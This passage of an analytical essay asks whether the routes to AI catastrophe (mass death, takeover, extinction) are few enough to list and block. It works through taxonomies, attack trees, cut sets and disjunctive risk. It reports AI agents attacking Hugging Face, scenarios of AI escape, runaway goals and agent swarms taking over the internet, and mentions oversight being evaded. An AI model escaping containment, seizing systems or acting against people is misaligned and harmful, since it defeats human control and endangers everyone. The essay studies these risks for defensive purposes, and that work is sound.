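# Whether the routes to AI catastrophe are few enough to list

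## What the dispute is about

AI companies and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Someone first has to decide which harms to test for, so a model can pass every test and still be dangerous in a way the testers never thought of. How much this matters depends on how many routes to catastrophe there are and whether people can list them all, and researchers disagree about both.

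Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Declare and Justify*. Testers first list the "threat vectors", the ways the model could cause harm. For each one, they design a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one, and try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or fixes the problem. If it fails, the testers and developer infer that the model is probably safe to release, but this inference is only as reliable as the list of threat vectors.

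In an example from *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), an official has to decide whether to allow the release of a model, and worries that it would let programmers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The testers use that worry to work out which abilities the model would need, then use those abilities to set the score at which they would call it dangerous. A different worry would have led to a different test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends the same order of work for misuse: first identify plausible harms, then set thresholds, then design the tests.

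In practice, testers mostly look for risks they already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard tests of AI safety. Of these, 170 checked only for familiar risks their designers had defined in advance, 33 searched for new variants of anticipated risks, and two looked for behaviour nobody had foreseen. Many of the 210 deal with things like biased or toxic answers, so the count is fairly weak evidence about catastrophes. The two open-ended tests did find surprises, including herding in groups of AI agents, which suggests that such searching is worthwhile. But there is no settled method for it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the systematic identification of events without historical precedent as an unsolved problem. Companies publish their own lists of the risks they test for,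 and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for its procedures to find risks outside its list.

How complete a list has to be depends on whose actions it must anticipate. Against human criminals, testers need to find whatever the criminals would find. Barnett and Thiergart think testers might manage that, though a hostile state with large resources would be much harder to match. An AI acting on its own might notice openings that no human has noticed, and they think nobody can currently justify assuming that the list is complete for future models of that kind. They want regulators to make developers state this assumption openly, and to halt development where the developer cannot defend it.

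### Routes and outcomes

A *route* is a sequence of steps by which an AI, or people using one, reaches a catastrophic outcome. People in this debate shift between several meanings of "catastrophic".

- A *mass-casualty event* kills very many people but leaves humanity and its institutions able to recover.
- A *takeover* is an outcome in which humans can no longer correct or remove an AI, or a small group using one, whether or not many people die.
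- *Extinction* is the death of every human being.

Suppose somebody uses AI to start a pandemic that kills one person in twenty, or some 400 million people. Few mass-casualty events, if any, have been on that scale. But most people are alive, governments and power companies partly function, and the survivors can still switch the AI off, so there has been neither extinction nor a takeover. Either outcome would require further steps, which a defender might be able to stop even after failing to stop the pandemic.

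Public estimates of the danger often blur these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, which makes estimates hard to compare. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10–20%, whereas Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In the same article, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, distinguishes more carefully between loss of control and mass death. Christiano thinks building superintelligence without better safeguards would mean permanently losing control of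 it, and that in that case most people could die.

Specialists have similar trouble with the phrase "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, collected definitions from laws, policy papers and the technical literature and found no consensus. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for AI models does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose a scale that sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, with extinction as the example of the strict kind. They leave human disempowerment off the scale because they consider it too uncertain to place. A permanent takeover in which nobody dies therefore has no obvious place on the scale,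 although many people would consider it among the worst possible outcomes.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who finds the list of AI catastrophes reassuringly short may be relying on any of these:

1. The routes are few.
2. We know them.
3. We can block them.

The routes to AI catastrophe could be few and experts could still fail to list them all. If there were exactly five routes to takeover, for example, a panel could write down four and believe it had finished, because a list with one route missing looks just like a complete list.

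The second can also be true while the third is false. Large-scale nuclear war has been a known route to mass death since the middle of the twentieth century, but no single defender can close it, because the warheads belong to several governments and each can dismantle only its own.

The third claim might hold without the second, because defenders could block a route they had never thought of if it happened to need something they already guard. This is why so much attention goes to *chokepoints*. A chokepoint is a material, facility, skill or permission that every known route of some kind requires. Much of the dispute is about whether a route nobody has imagined would require it too.

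The answer may also differ by outcome. An AI, or a group using one, could hold power over people it never physically reaches, whereas whatever causes extinction has to reach everyone. Someone could therefore consistently think that there are few routes to extinction but many to takeover.

Evidence about one claim often has little to do with the others. For example, the finding that most safety tests cover only familiar risks is a reason to doubt the second claim, but hardly a reason to doubt the first. Such tests may miss some risks, but that doesn't mean there are many they could miss.

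### The two positions

People who trust in chokepoints argue that killing a large part of humanity, or holding power against everyone who wants to take it back, requires physical resources as well as intelligence. An attacker would need pathogens, the ingredients of weapons, control over infrastructure, or a great deal of computing power. These are scarce and mostly visible, and governments have long experience of guarding some of them. People who hold this view argue that even a plan they haven't foreseen would have to go through places they can watch, and that anyone who warns of catastrophe should be able to say roughly how it would happen. A 2025 RAND study took this approach to human extinction, and Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* presented the case to general readers. On this view, the sensible response to AI risk is to find the chokepoints and spend money on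 guarding them.

The other side argues that a list of routes includes only what its makers thought of, and that an opponent that plans better than they do will look for routes they missed. The defenders have to close every route because the attacker needs only one. Being unable to name the route in advance is weak evidence that there isn't one, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a version of this argument about testing. It argues that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, and that current evaluations are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to draw out everything a model can do. People who hold this view usually support better guarding of pathogens and weapons materials, but they object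 to treating a list of guarded routes as grounds for building an AI that could plan better than the people who wrote the list.

### How the question became public

Until September 2026 this was mostly an argument among specialists. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the public was already uneasy. Then on September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..." (quoted in Klare 2026, *How AI Could Kill Us All*). The statement drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. On September 12 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published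 an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and warned that a more capable swarm of AI agents might soon seize computers across the internet (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

Politicians joined in within days. Senator Bernie Sanders told a conference in Washington that a country racing towards a cliff should brake, and President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a poll from that week in which 64% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The pollster is aligned with the Democratic Party, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions in its AI surveys, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

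Readers wanted to know exactly how AI would kill everyone, and news outlets published explanations. Axios ran an explainer the day after Coxon's resignation. Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) followed on September 17. On September 23, the Associated Press distributed its own list, which ABC News published the same day as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

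The researchers who had given the warnings said less about scenarios. Coxon admitted needing to explain better how AI would end humanity, but added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." People who think a catastrophe would have to pass through one of a few chokepoints count this difficulty against the warning, while people who expect to lose to a better planner would expect it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and help the companies recruit.

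The Associated Press list, in the fuller copy that ran as Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), included the following:

- **Nuclear winter.** AI systems provoke countries into firing nuclear missiles at each other. RAND's researchers thought that safeguards in the command systems rule this out "at present", but that this could change if militaries build AI into their decisions or an AI gains unauthorised access.
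- **Bioweapons.** AI helps people to create a new or more dangerous pathogen. In the version the agency took from RAND, humans still plan and carry out the attack.
- **Runaway AI.** An AI pursues a goal and people get in its way. The illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine with orders to make as many paper clips as possible, which ends by turning the Earth into paper-clip factories.
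- **AI internet takeover.** A swarm of AI agents seizes computers across the internet. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, adds that this could mean attacks on power grids, water, transport and banks. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that security experts doubted it was feasible.

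These entries differ in kind. The first two name a weapon. "Runaway AI" gives a reason why an AI might act against people, and the paper-clip story goes from the machine's orders to a planet of factories without describing the steps between. The internet takeover does describe a means of attack, but Amodei put the damage at billions of dollars, which is far short of extinction and need not involve mass casualties. Someone trying to prevent any of the four would need much more detail to know what to block.

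## Broad categories of harm and concrete plans

A *coarse category* is a broad class of harm, such as "biological" or "intended by a state", that leaves the steps open. A *concrete plan* is a specific sequence of steps, detailed enough for a defender to block one of them. Coarse categories can easily cover every AI catastrophe. For example, a list containing only "nuclear war" and "anything else" has no gaps, but the second category is too broad for anyone to prepare for.

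### A list that is complete by logic

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?". Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and Jacob Tsimerman a mathematician at Toronto. They use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort every omnicide involving AI with two questions:

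1. Did an intent to kill lie behind it? If not, it was unintentional.
2. If so, who had the intent: a state, some other institution, individuals, or the AI itself?

The categories cover every possible omnicide. The first question has only two possible answers. For the second, whoever intended the killing was either an AI or a human, and a human acts for a government, for some other organisation, or for neither.

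Some cases fit more than one category. Suppose a government pays a cult to spread a disease designed by an AI that also wants everyone dead. Critch and Tsimerman put such a case in the first category it fits, in the order above, so this one counts as intended by a state. People can also disagree about whether an AI can intend anything, which may change a case's category but doesn't remove it from the list. Someone who thinks an AI can't would count the machine that turns the Earth into paper-clip factories as an unintentional omnicide, while someone else might count it as intended by the AI.

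The categories are even broader than their names suggest. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who kills bystanders along with the target has murdered them all. They therefore count a war that wipes out humanity as "intentional omnicide by states" even if every government involved hoped to survive it. Their example is such a war. Countries use drone fleets with automatic rules for retaliation to guard their borders, and each violation sets off a bigger one until almost everyone is dead. The same category would include a government that wanted everyone dead, though preventing that would take quite different measures.

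*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, using a method from engineering called a fault tree. To draw one, an engineer starts with the failure to be avoided and splits it by some condition, then splits the results again. If the branches at every split cover all the possibilities, so do the end points. Critch and Russell point out that an earlier taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy had a gap because it assumed that an AI's creators share one intention, which may not be true when harm comes from many systems built for different purposes. They also warn that a complete list can be useless, such as one that sorts all disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

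A tree is also complete only for the event at its top. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because nobody is killed. A takeover that leaves everyone alive is outside their tree for the same reason.

### What a defender would still need to know

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals, companies sell access to realistic simulations of the world. Some customers commit simulated atrocities for fun and compete on leaderboards. A few groups of customers actually want humanity dead. They and their AI systems rehearse a worldwide attack in the simulations until they have worked out all the problems. Then they carry it out, and most or all people die in the attack and the fighting that follows.

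The story never describes the attack. A defender who took it seriously would still have to find out:

- what weapon the attackers use, and what they need in order to get it
- how many attackers there are, and whether they need help from people with special access
- how the attack reaches people in remote places
- how many of the deaths come from the later fighting, which someone might be able to stop
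- whether a simulation company could tell these rehearsals from everyone else's games
- how much time passes between the last rehearsal and the attack.

If the first of these questions isn't answered, the health ministry, the nuclear regulator and the power companies could each reasonably assume that the problem was somebody else's. The rehearsal is the only visible thing anyone could interfere with, and the attackers might manage without it.

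In the more detailed story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments secretly develops a pathogen, along with a vaccine for its own staff, and releases the pathogen from drones. A defender could try to detect the secret programme, stop the drones or produce a vaccine quickly. But this is only one plan that one kind of institution might follow, and stopping it would leave the other plans in the category untouched. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about such chains in general. They argue that each step from the first failure to extinction needs its own evidence, and that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but one has to check the alternatives before claiming that the overall risk has fallen.

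Critch and Tsimerman say that each of the five cases calls for different preventive measures, but they leave those measures out of the paper and don't claim to have given defenders a plan. They mainly wanted to make extinction easier to discuss in public, and a plausible story is enough for that.

### Lists sorted by other principles

People who start from different questions get different lists, as risk analysts are used to seeing. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) noted in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem.

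Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to know which defences to build. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* they therefore group dangers by the kind of defence that would help:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without realising it.
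- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

These categories are about as coarse as Critch and Tsimerman's, but a developer can do more with them. It can guard against misuse by restricting and monitoring its users, and against misalignment by treating the AI itself as an untrusted insider and limiting its access. Neither measure requires knowing the attacker's exact plan. However, the DeepMind researchers still start from concrete pathways when testing.

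They say that the four areas overlap and are not exhaustive. One gap that seems important is the case where the head of an AI company uses an obedient AI to seize power. By the definitions above, this isn't misuse, because the developer wants it to happen. It isn't misalignment or a mistake either, because the AI does what its developer intends. And if stopping one person would have prevented it, it isn't a structural risk. If nearly everyone died, the case would fit under institutions or individuals in Critch and Tsimerman's tree.

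*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and sorts them in two ways. One of these, the causal taxonomy, records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the AI's release. Each question also has an "other" answer, so every risk fits somewhere, but 21% of the risks coded by who caused them were labeled "other".

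The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Much of the argument about chokepoints concerns risks within that subdomain, so the taxonomy can't help settle it.

The repository is useful for finding what a particular list has left out. On average, the lists that Slattery and colleagues examined covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% covered risks from AI systems interacting with each other. But the repository doesn't include dangers that are missing from all 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some precision for comprehensiveness, and they did not record how likely or severe each risk is.

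*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) tries to provide both kinds of description. It first rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intended, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, and whether one agent or many are involved. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks get the same rating on six of the seven. The only difference is that humans carry out the weapons attack, while a cyberattack might need no human. A reader with only the ratings could hardly tell whether to prepare by stockpiling vaccines or by repairing software.

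Chin then adds a step-by-step pathway for each risk. In the biological one, a developer releases an AI design tool, a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and people are harmed. Defenders can use the pathway to see where to act. They might limit the tool's abilities beforehand, or prepare to contain the outbreak afterwards. But Chin says each pathway is just one scenario, and there may be other plausible ones. The list of six risks is also incomplete, since Chin chose them partly because people commonly discuss them. For a sudden AI takeover, Chin had to borrow the pathway from a work of fiction, and notes that arguments for this risk typically don't describe the physical steps.

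### Why completeness costs detail

We can generally be surer that a list of harms is complete when its categories are broad, but such a list is less useful to a defender. A broad category includes almost no detail about how the harm happens, so a new plan is unlikely to fall outside it. Adding any detail that would help someone block a plan also excludes the plans that lack that detail.

Splitting the categories further does not solve this problem. We could divide "intended by an institution" into "with a pathogen" and "without a pathogen", then divide the pathogens by how they spread, and after twenty such splits the tree would be very detailed and still complete. But every split creates a branch defined only by what it lacks, and "without a pathogen" is hardly more useful to a defender than the original category. The tree is complete only because it includes these leftover branches, and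 an *unlisted route*, one that works but is not on the defenders' list, would fall in one of them.

Nuclear engineers had this argument decades ago. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated the chances of accidents. Critics objected that the list of possible accidents is infinite, so they would never trust a finite one. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed adding a category called "other", which would make the list logically complete. They admitted that this looked like a trick, but thought it was a little more than that, because it turned the objection into a question that one can try to answer: what probability should "other" have? One piece of evidence is always available, which is that no accident of that type has happened yet. If one had, it would already be on the list.

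The value of that evidence depends on the technology. It is somewhat reassuring for reactors of a familiar design that have run for decades, but much less so for AI systems that can do things no earlier system could. It is worth very little for extinction, since no one would survive to add it to the list.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* reports a 2019 survey that asked researchers for the probabilities of five AI risk scenarios and of "other". The median for "other" was 20%. The researchers weren't confident in their answers (median confidence was 2 out of 7), so the exact figure means little, but they evidently didn't think the five scenarios covered everything. Some described failures among automated systems or a slow erosion of values, and Martin used these descriptions to make new categories such as "decay" and "totalitarianism".

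This process probably fits the account of the philosopher Chloé de Canson (2024), who argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that when we become aware of a new possibility, we learn to draw finer distinctions among the possibilities we already allowed for, including those in a catch-all like "other". On this view, no discovery could show that a list containing "other" was incomplete, so the completeness of such a list is no evidence of safety.

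*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no objective criterion for a "sufficient" set of scenarios, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have had years to classify attacks. It suggests that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they add up only the scenarios that somebody chose to model. The experts also doubted that more detail always helps, since a very detailed model built on poor data can look accurate while its results depend on guesses.

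### How concrete is "engineered pathogen"?

To a legislator, "engineered pathogen" is fairly concrete. Governments can license laboratories, pay for disease surveillance and require AI companies to test for the danger. Jackson and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act already names AI-assisted bioweapon development among the severe harms that large developers' safety frameworks must address.

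To a biologist, the phrase "engineered pathogen" is very coarse. It covers viruses, bacteria and fungi, some of which spread through the air and some only by contact, and a vaccine against one would be useless against most of the others. It would also cover mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, but nobody could have learned of that danger from the phrase alone.

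Kaplan and Garrick similarly noticed that the reactor accident "pipe break" is a category containing breaks of many kinds and sizes. Engineers can still use the category because one emergency cooling system can deal with many different breaks. This suggests, as a rough test, that a category is concrete enough for a particular defender if that defender can do something that works against everything in it.

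By this test, "engineered pathogen" is concrete to the legislator only if the legislator's measures would catch every engineered pathogen. Licensing laboratories would catch them all only if nobody could make one elsewhere. The category feels concrete because the legislator assumes this, and the assumption could be wrong. Airlines had long treated hijacking as a known threat before September 11, 2001, but they had designed their defences for hijackers who wanted to land.

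Some of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about what to count. People who say the routes are few are often counting means, such as pathogens or nuclear weapons, while those who say they are endless are counting plans. Both can be right. Thousands of car journeys lead off an island with two bridges, but closing the bridges stops them all. Security engineers make this sort of count with attack graphs, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker can take to reach a goal.

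Specifying the level of detail settles part of the dispute. Every omnicide is either intended or unintended, so a list of those two categories is complete, and nobody seriously claims to have listed every concrete plan. At the level of means, people still disagree about whether the list is complete, and whether all the plans that use a given means, including those nobody has thought of, share a step that defenders can guard. Defenders who rely on chokepoints need both to be true.

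## Counting routes and counting the points that block them

Security engineers often draw an attacker's possible plans as an *attack tree*. The attacker's goal is at the top, with the ways of achieving it below, and each of those may have sub-goals. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) used the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. To learn the combination, the thief can find it written down or get it from the owner.

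Some of these steps are alternatives, so the thief needs only one, while others are parts of a single plan and are all required. Eavesdropping, for example, works only if the thief is listening and the owner says the combination aloud. The analyst marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible and works upwards to find which attacks are possible. In Schneier's tree, this leaves two attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

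The analyst can also put a price on each step and work out how much a defence achieves, which depends on the attacker's other options. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If a pay rise for that person raised the price of the bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would still cost only $60,000, because the thief could hire someone to make threats instead.

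An *attack graph* is similar, but its branches can rejoin, so several routes can pass through the same intermediate position. Analysts used to draw these graphs by hand, which is impractical beyond about a hundred points. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, showed how a computer could generate the whole graph from a description of the network.

### Diagrams of AI catastrophe

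The fault trees that Critch and Russell used to sort AI harms are similar to attack trees but older. They come from American aerospace and missile programmes of the 1960s. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), fault tree analysis has repeatedly revealed weaknesses that expert engineers had missed.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew a fault tree for AI. The event at the top is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

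- such self-improvement is possible
- someone builds an AI that can begin it
- containment of the AI fails
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Preventing any one of these would be enough, but most of them can come about in several ways. For instance, an AI that can improve itself might have a new design or copy a human brain, and Barrett and Baum add a branch for any other kind. They also didn't know how some branches combine. Safety measures built in before the AI starts improving itself might be enough, or developers might need further measures while it does so. Barrett and Baum labelled such junctions "AND/OR?" and assigned no probabilities.

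Their tree has no branches for how the AI would cause the catastrophe once it had the power to do so. The chokepoints in it are in the development of AI, so it doesn't show whether pathogens or weapons materials are chokepoints too.

Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using attack graphs to map the stepping stones that recur across many takeover stories, since the stories themselves are exponentially many. Morgan S also distinguishes an AI's cognitive abilities, such as the ability to design something, from the physical equipment it starts with. An AI in charge of a large robot army could take over with much less cognitive ability than one confined to computers under heavy controls.

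Giving an AI equipment moves its starting point on the graph closer to the goal. Increasing its ability adds connections, because steps that used to be impossible become possible. A government could in principle keep a register of the laboratories and weapons that AI systems control, but it can only estimate what those systems are able to work out. Either change can also make a chokepoint useless. For example, strict checks on who may enter a laboratory do little to stop an AI that the laboratory's owners have already connected to the machines.

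### Many routes through a few points

Suppose a takeover has five stages with ten options each, and any option at one stage can lead to any option at the next. Then there are 10⁵ = 100,000 routes. Blocking one option leaves 90,000 open. To close every route, the defender has to block all ten options in at least one stage.

Now suppose the third stage has only two options. There are still 10 × 10 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 routes, far more than anyone could investigate one by one, but blocking those two options closes all of them. Blocking two options at any other stage would leave 16,000 open.

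A *cut set* is a set of points in an attack graph whose blocking closes every route drawn in it. (Fault-tree engineers use the term for something quite different. As Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain, their "minimal cut set" is a smallest combination of failures that causes the accident.)

In 1927 the mathematician Karl Menger proved a theorem that gives the size of the smallest cut set. If the start isn't connected directly to the goal, the smallest number of intermediate points that block every route equals the largest number of routes that share no intermediate points. Fewer blocks can't be enough, because ten routes that share no intermediate points need ten separate blocks. It is harder to prove that this number of blocks is always enough. In the example, the largest number of separate routes is two, since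 a third would have to reuse one of the two options at stage three.

The chokepoint view can hold however many routes there are, but it requires a small cut set, meaning a few points that together block every route. The way to object is to identify routes of which no two share a point. Guarding only three points would leave at least one of four such routes open.

Menger's theorem applies to chains in which each step leads to the next, but in real graphs an attacker may need several things at once. Suppose an attack needs any two of three ingredients, A, B and C, so the possible combinations are AB, AC and BC. The defender has to block two ingredients, because blocking only A leaves BC. A careless use of the theorem would suggest that one block is enough, because any two of the combinations share an ingredient. Counting separate routes still gives a lower limit on the number of blocks needed,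 but the true number can be higher.

One security measure may also block many steps, as when a single software update repairs every machine in an office. Jha and colleagues studied how to find the smallest set of measures that makes a network safe. They showed that this problem is "NP-complete", one of a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. Their algorithm finds a set that may be larger than necessary, with a proven limit on how much larger. So even a defender with a complete graph may have trouble finding the smallest set of measures that blocks every route.

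Blocking some small cut sets would mean giving up too much. Every route to AI catastrophe involves somebody building or running a sufficiently capable AI, so that step is a cut set by itself. People who want to halt AI development are in effect proposing to block it. When others talk about chokepoints, they usually mean things like scarce materials, which could be restricted while AI development continues.

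Defenders can also put a lot of effort into blocking a point that attackers can go around. Schneier drew an attack tree for PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about the length of the encryption key, but an attacker could much more easily record what they typed or alter the program on their computer. He compared lengthening the key to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

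### The disjunctive argument

People who expect AI to go badly often say that the risk is *disjunctive*, meaning that things could go wrong in several ways and any one would be enough. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) develops this view at length, and the shorter *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) explains one reason for it. If people discuss only one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over, critics can rightly object that the story depends on many specific details. Showing that other stories end equally badly answers that objection.

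In the opposite kind of model, called *conjunctive*, disaster requires several conditions to hold together. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that disaster in such a model can be no more probable than the least probable condition, whereas in a disjunctive model it is at least as probable as the most probable route. The paper's example of a conjunctive model is Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of existential risk from power-seeking AI.

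Sotala's summary gives no probabilities, but made-up ones can show how the argument works. Suppose there are 20 routes, each with a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, and that they're independent, so the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of catastrophe. Someone could correctly judge each route very unlikely even though the overall risk is about one in three.

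Now suppose instead that all 20 routes need the same step, and that the attacker has a 10% chance of managing it. The total can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are. If each route still has a 2% chance overall, it must have a 20% chance once the attacker is past the shared step. The total is then 0.1 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 9.9%. The two cases diverge as routes are added:

| Number of routes, each with a 2% chance | Total if independent | Total if all need the shared step |
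|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Defenders should spend their money differently in the two cases. Completely closing one of 20 independent routes would reduce the total risk only from 33% to 32%, whereas blocking the shared step would reduce it to zero.

Sotala's alternatives fall into groups, such as ways for an AI to become dangerously capable and ways for it to gain autonomy, and a scenario takes something from each group. This looks a lot like the example with five stages. The list is good evidence that the stages have many options, but it doesn't show that the complete routes are independent or that no stage is narrow.

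Still, some of the groups are wider than a defender might assume. An AI could gain autonomy by escaping, but Sotala also lists reasons why people might release one voluntarily, including commercial pressure and misplaced confidence that it is safe. Preventing escapes would not prevent these voluntary releases. The list of dangerous capabilities contains biological warfare, cyberwarfare, social manipulation and "something else". The three named capabilities seem to need quite different materials, so guarding a single material probably wouldn't be enough to stop them all.

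Jackson and colleagues found that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling the connections properly is laborious because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs for five quantities to 45 for ten.

Assuming independence can make the risk look too high or too low. If all 20 routes depend on the same abilities, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case where they always do, the total risk is 2% instead of 33%. But the steps within a single route are also likely to succeed or fail together. A route with five steps, each with a 50% chance, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if an AI that can do one of them can do them all. People may therefore be wrongly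 assuming independence when they multiply many small probabilities to show that a scenario is far-fetched, as well as when they add up many scenarios to show that disaster is likely.

Repeated attempts aren't independent either. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI that detects phishing. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so if we assume every attempt has the same chance of success, we will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

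### What one missing connection can do

A cut set closes only the routes that appear in the graph somebody has drawn. In the example with 20,000 routes, suppose the third stage really has three options and the defenders know of two. They block both and believe they're safe, but 10,000 routes are still open. Or suppose they know all the options but miss one connection, from an option at the second stage straight to an option at the fourth. That connection leaves 100 routes open around the blocked stage.

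However, the defenders could have missed a thousand options at each of the other stages without harm, as long as every route still went through the two points they had blocked. I think the best thing about the chokepoint approach is that it can work even when defenders are wrong about most of the graph.

 They do have to be right about the narrow stage, and about there being no way around it.

A computer can't add an option that people left out. Jha and colleagues proved that their graphs are exhaustive, but only relative to the description of the network that the computer starts from. Their example includes four kinds of attack, so a fifth kind would never appear in the graph, however thorough the search. They also expect any large network to contain holes that even the most diligent administrator has missed. Schneier recommends giving a finished attack tree to someone else to extend, perhaps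 several times over some months, and accepts that an attack may still be missing.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) makes a similar point about boundaries, using the example of a telephone. An analyst can study just the instrument on the desk, or include the wires to the pole, or the whole national network, and this choice determines how comprehensive the analysis is. Even a flawless analysis will miss a fault that lies outside the chosen boundary.

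Graphs of AI catastrophe are at a much earlier stage than graphs of computer networks. Jackson and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attackers' steps, called MITRE ATT&CK, and that no equivalent exists for loss of control, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Most existing risk models are also static and assume one likely attack against one fixed defence. A cut set that is complete today could fail in a year if a new AI can do something that no earlier one could.

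### What each side has to show

Someone who relies on chokepoints needs to explain why the narrow stage has so few options. "We know of only two options" is a weak reason, because the opponent's objection is that there may be a third. An argument from physics or biology that any successful attack must use one of the two would be much stronger. The defender must also be able to block both options with measures people will accept, and show that no AI already has the equipment that would put it past the narrow stage.

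Someone who expects an unlisted route has to show more than that many plans exist. They have to either describe routes that share no point a defender could guard, or argue that a better planner would find a way through or around the narrow stage itself, since new options anywhere else would make no difference. Anyone who infers a high probability of catastrophe from a long list of routes also has to explain why those routes wouldn't mostly fail together.

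## The argument from physical chokepoints

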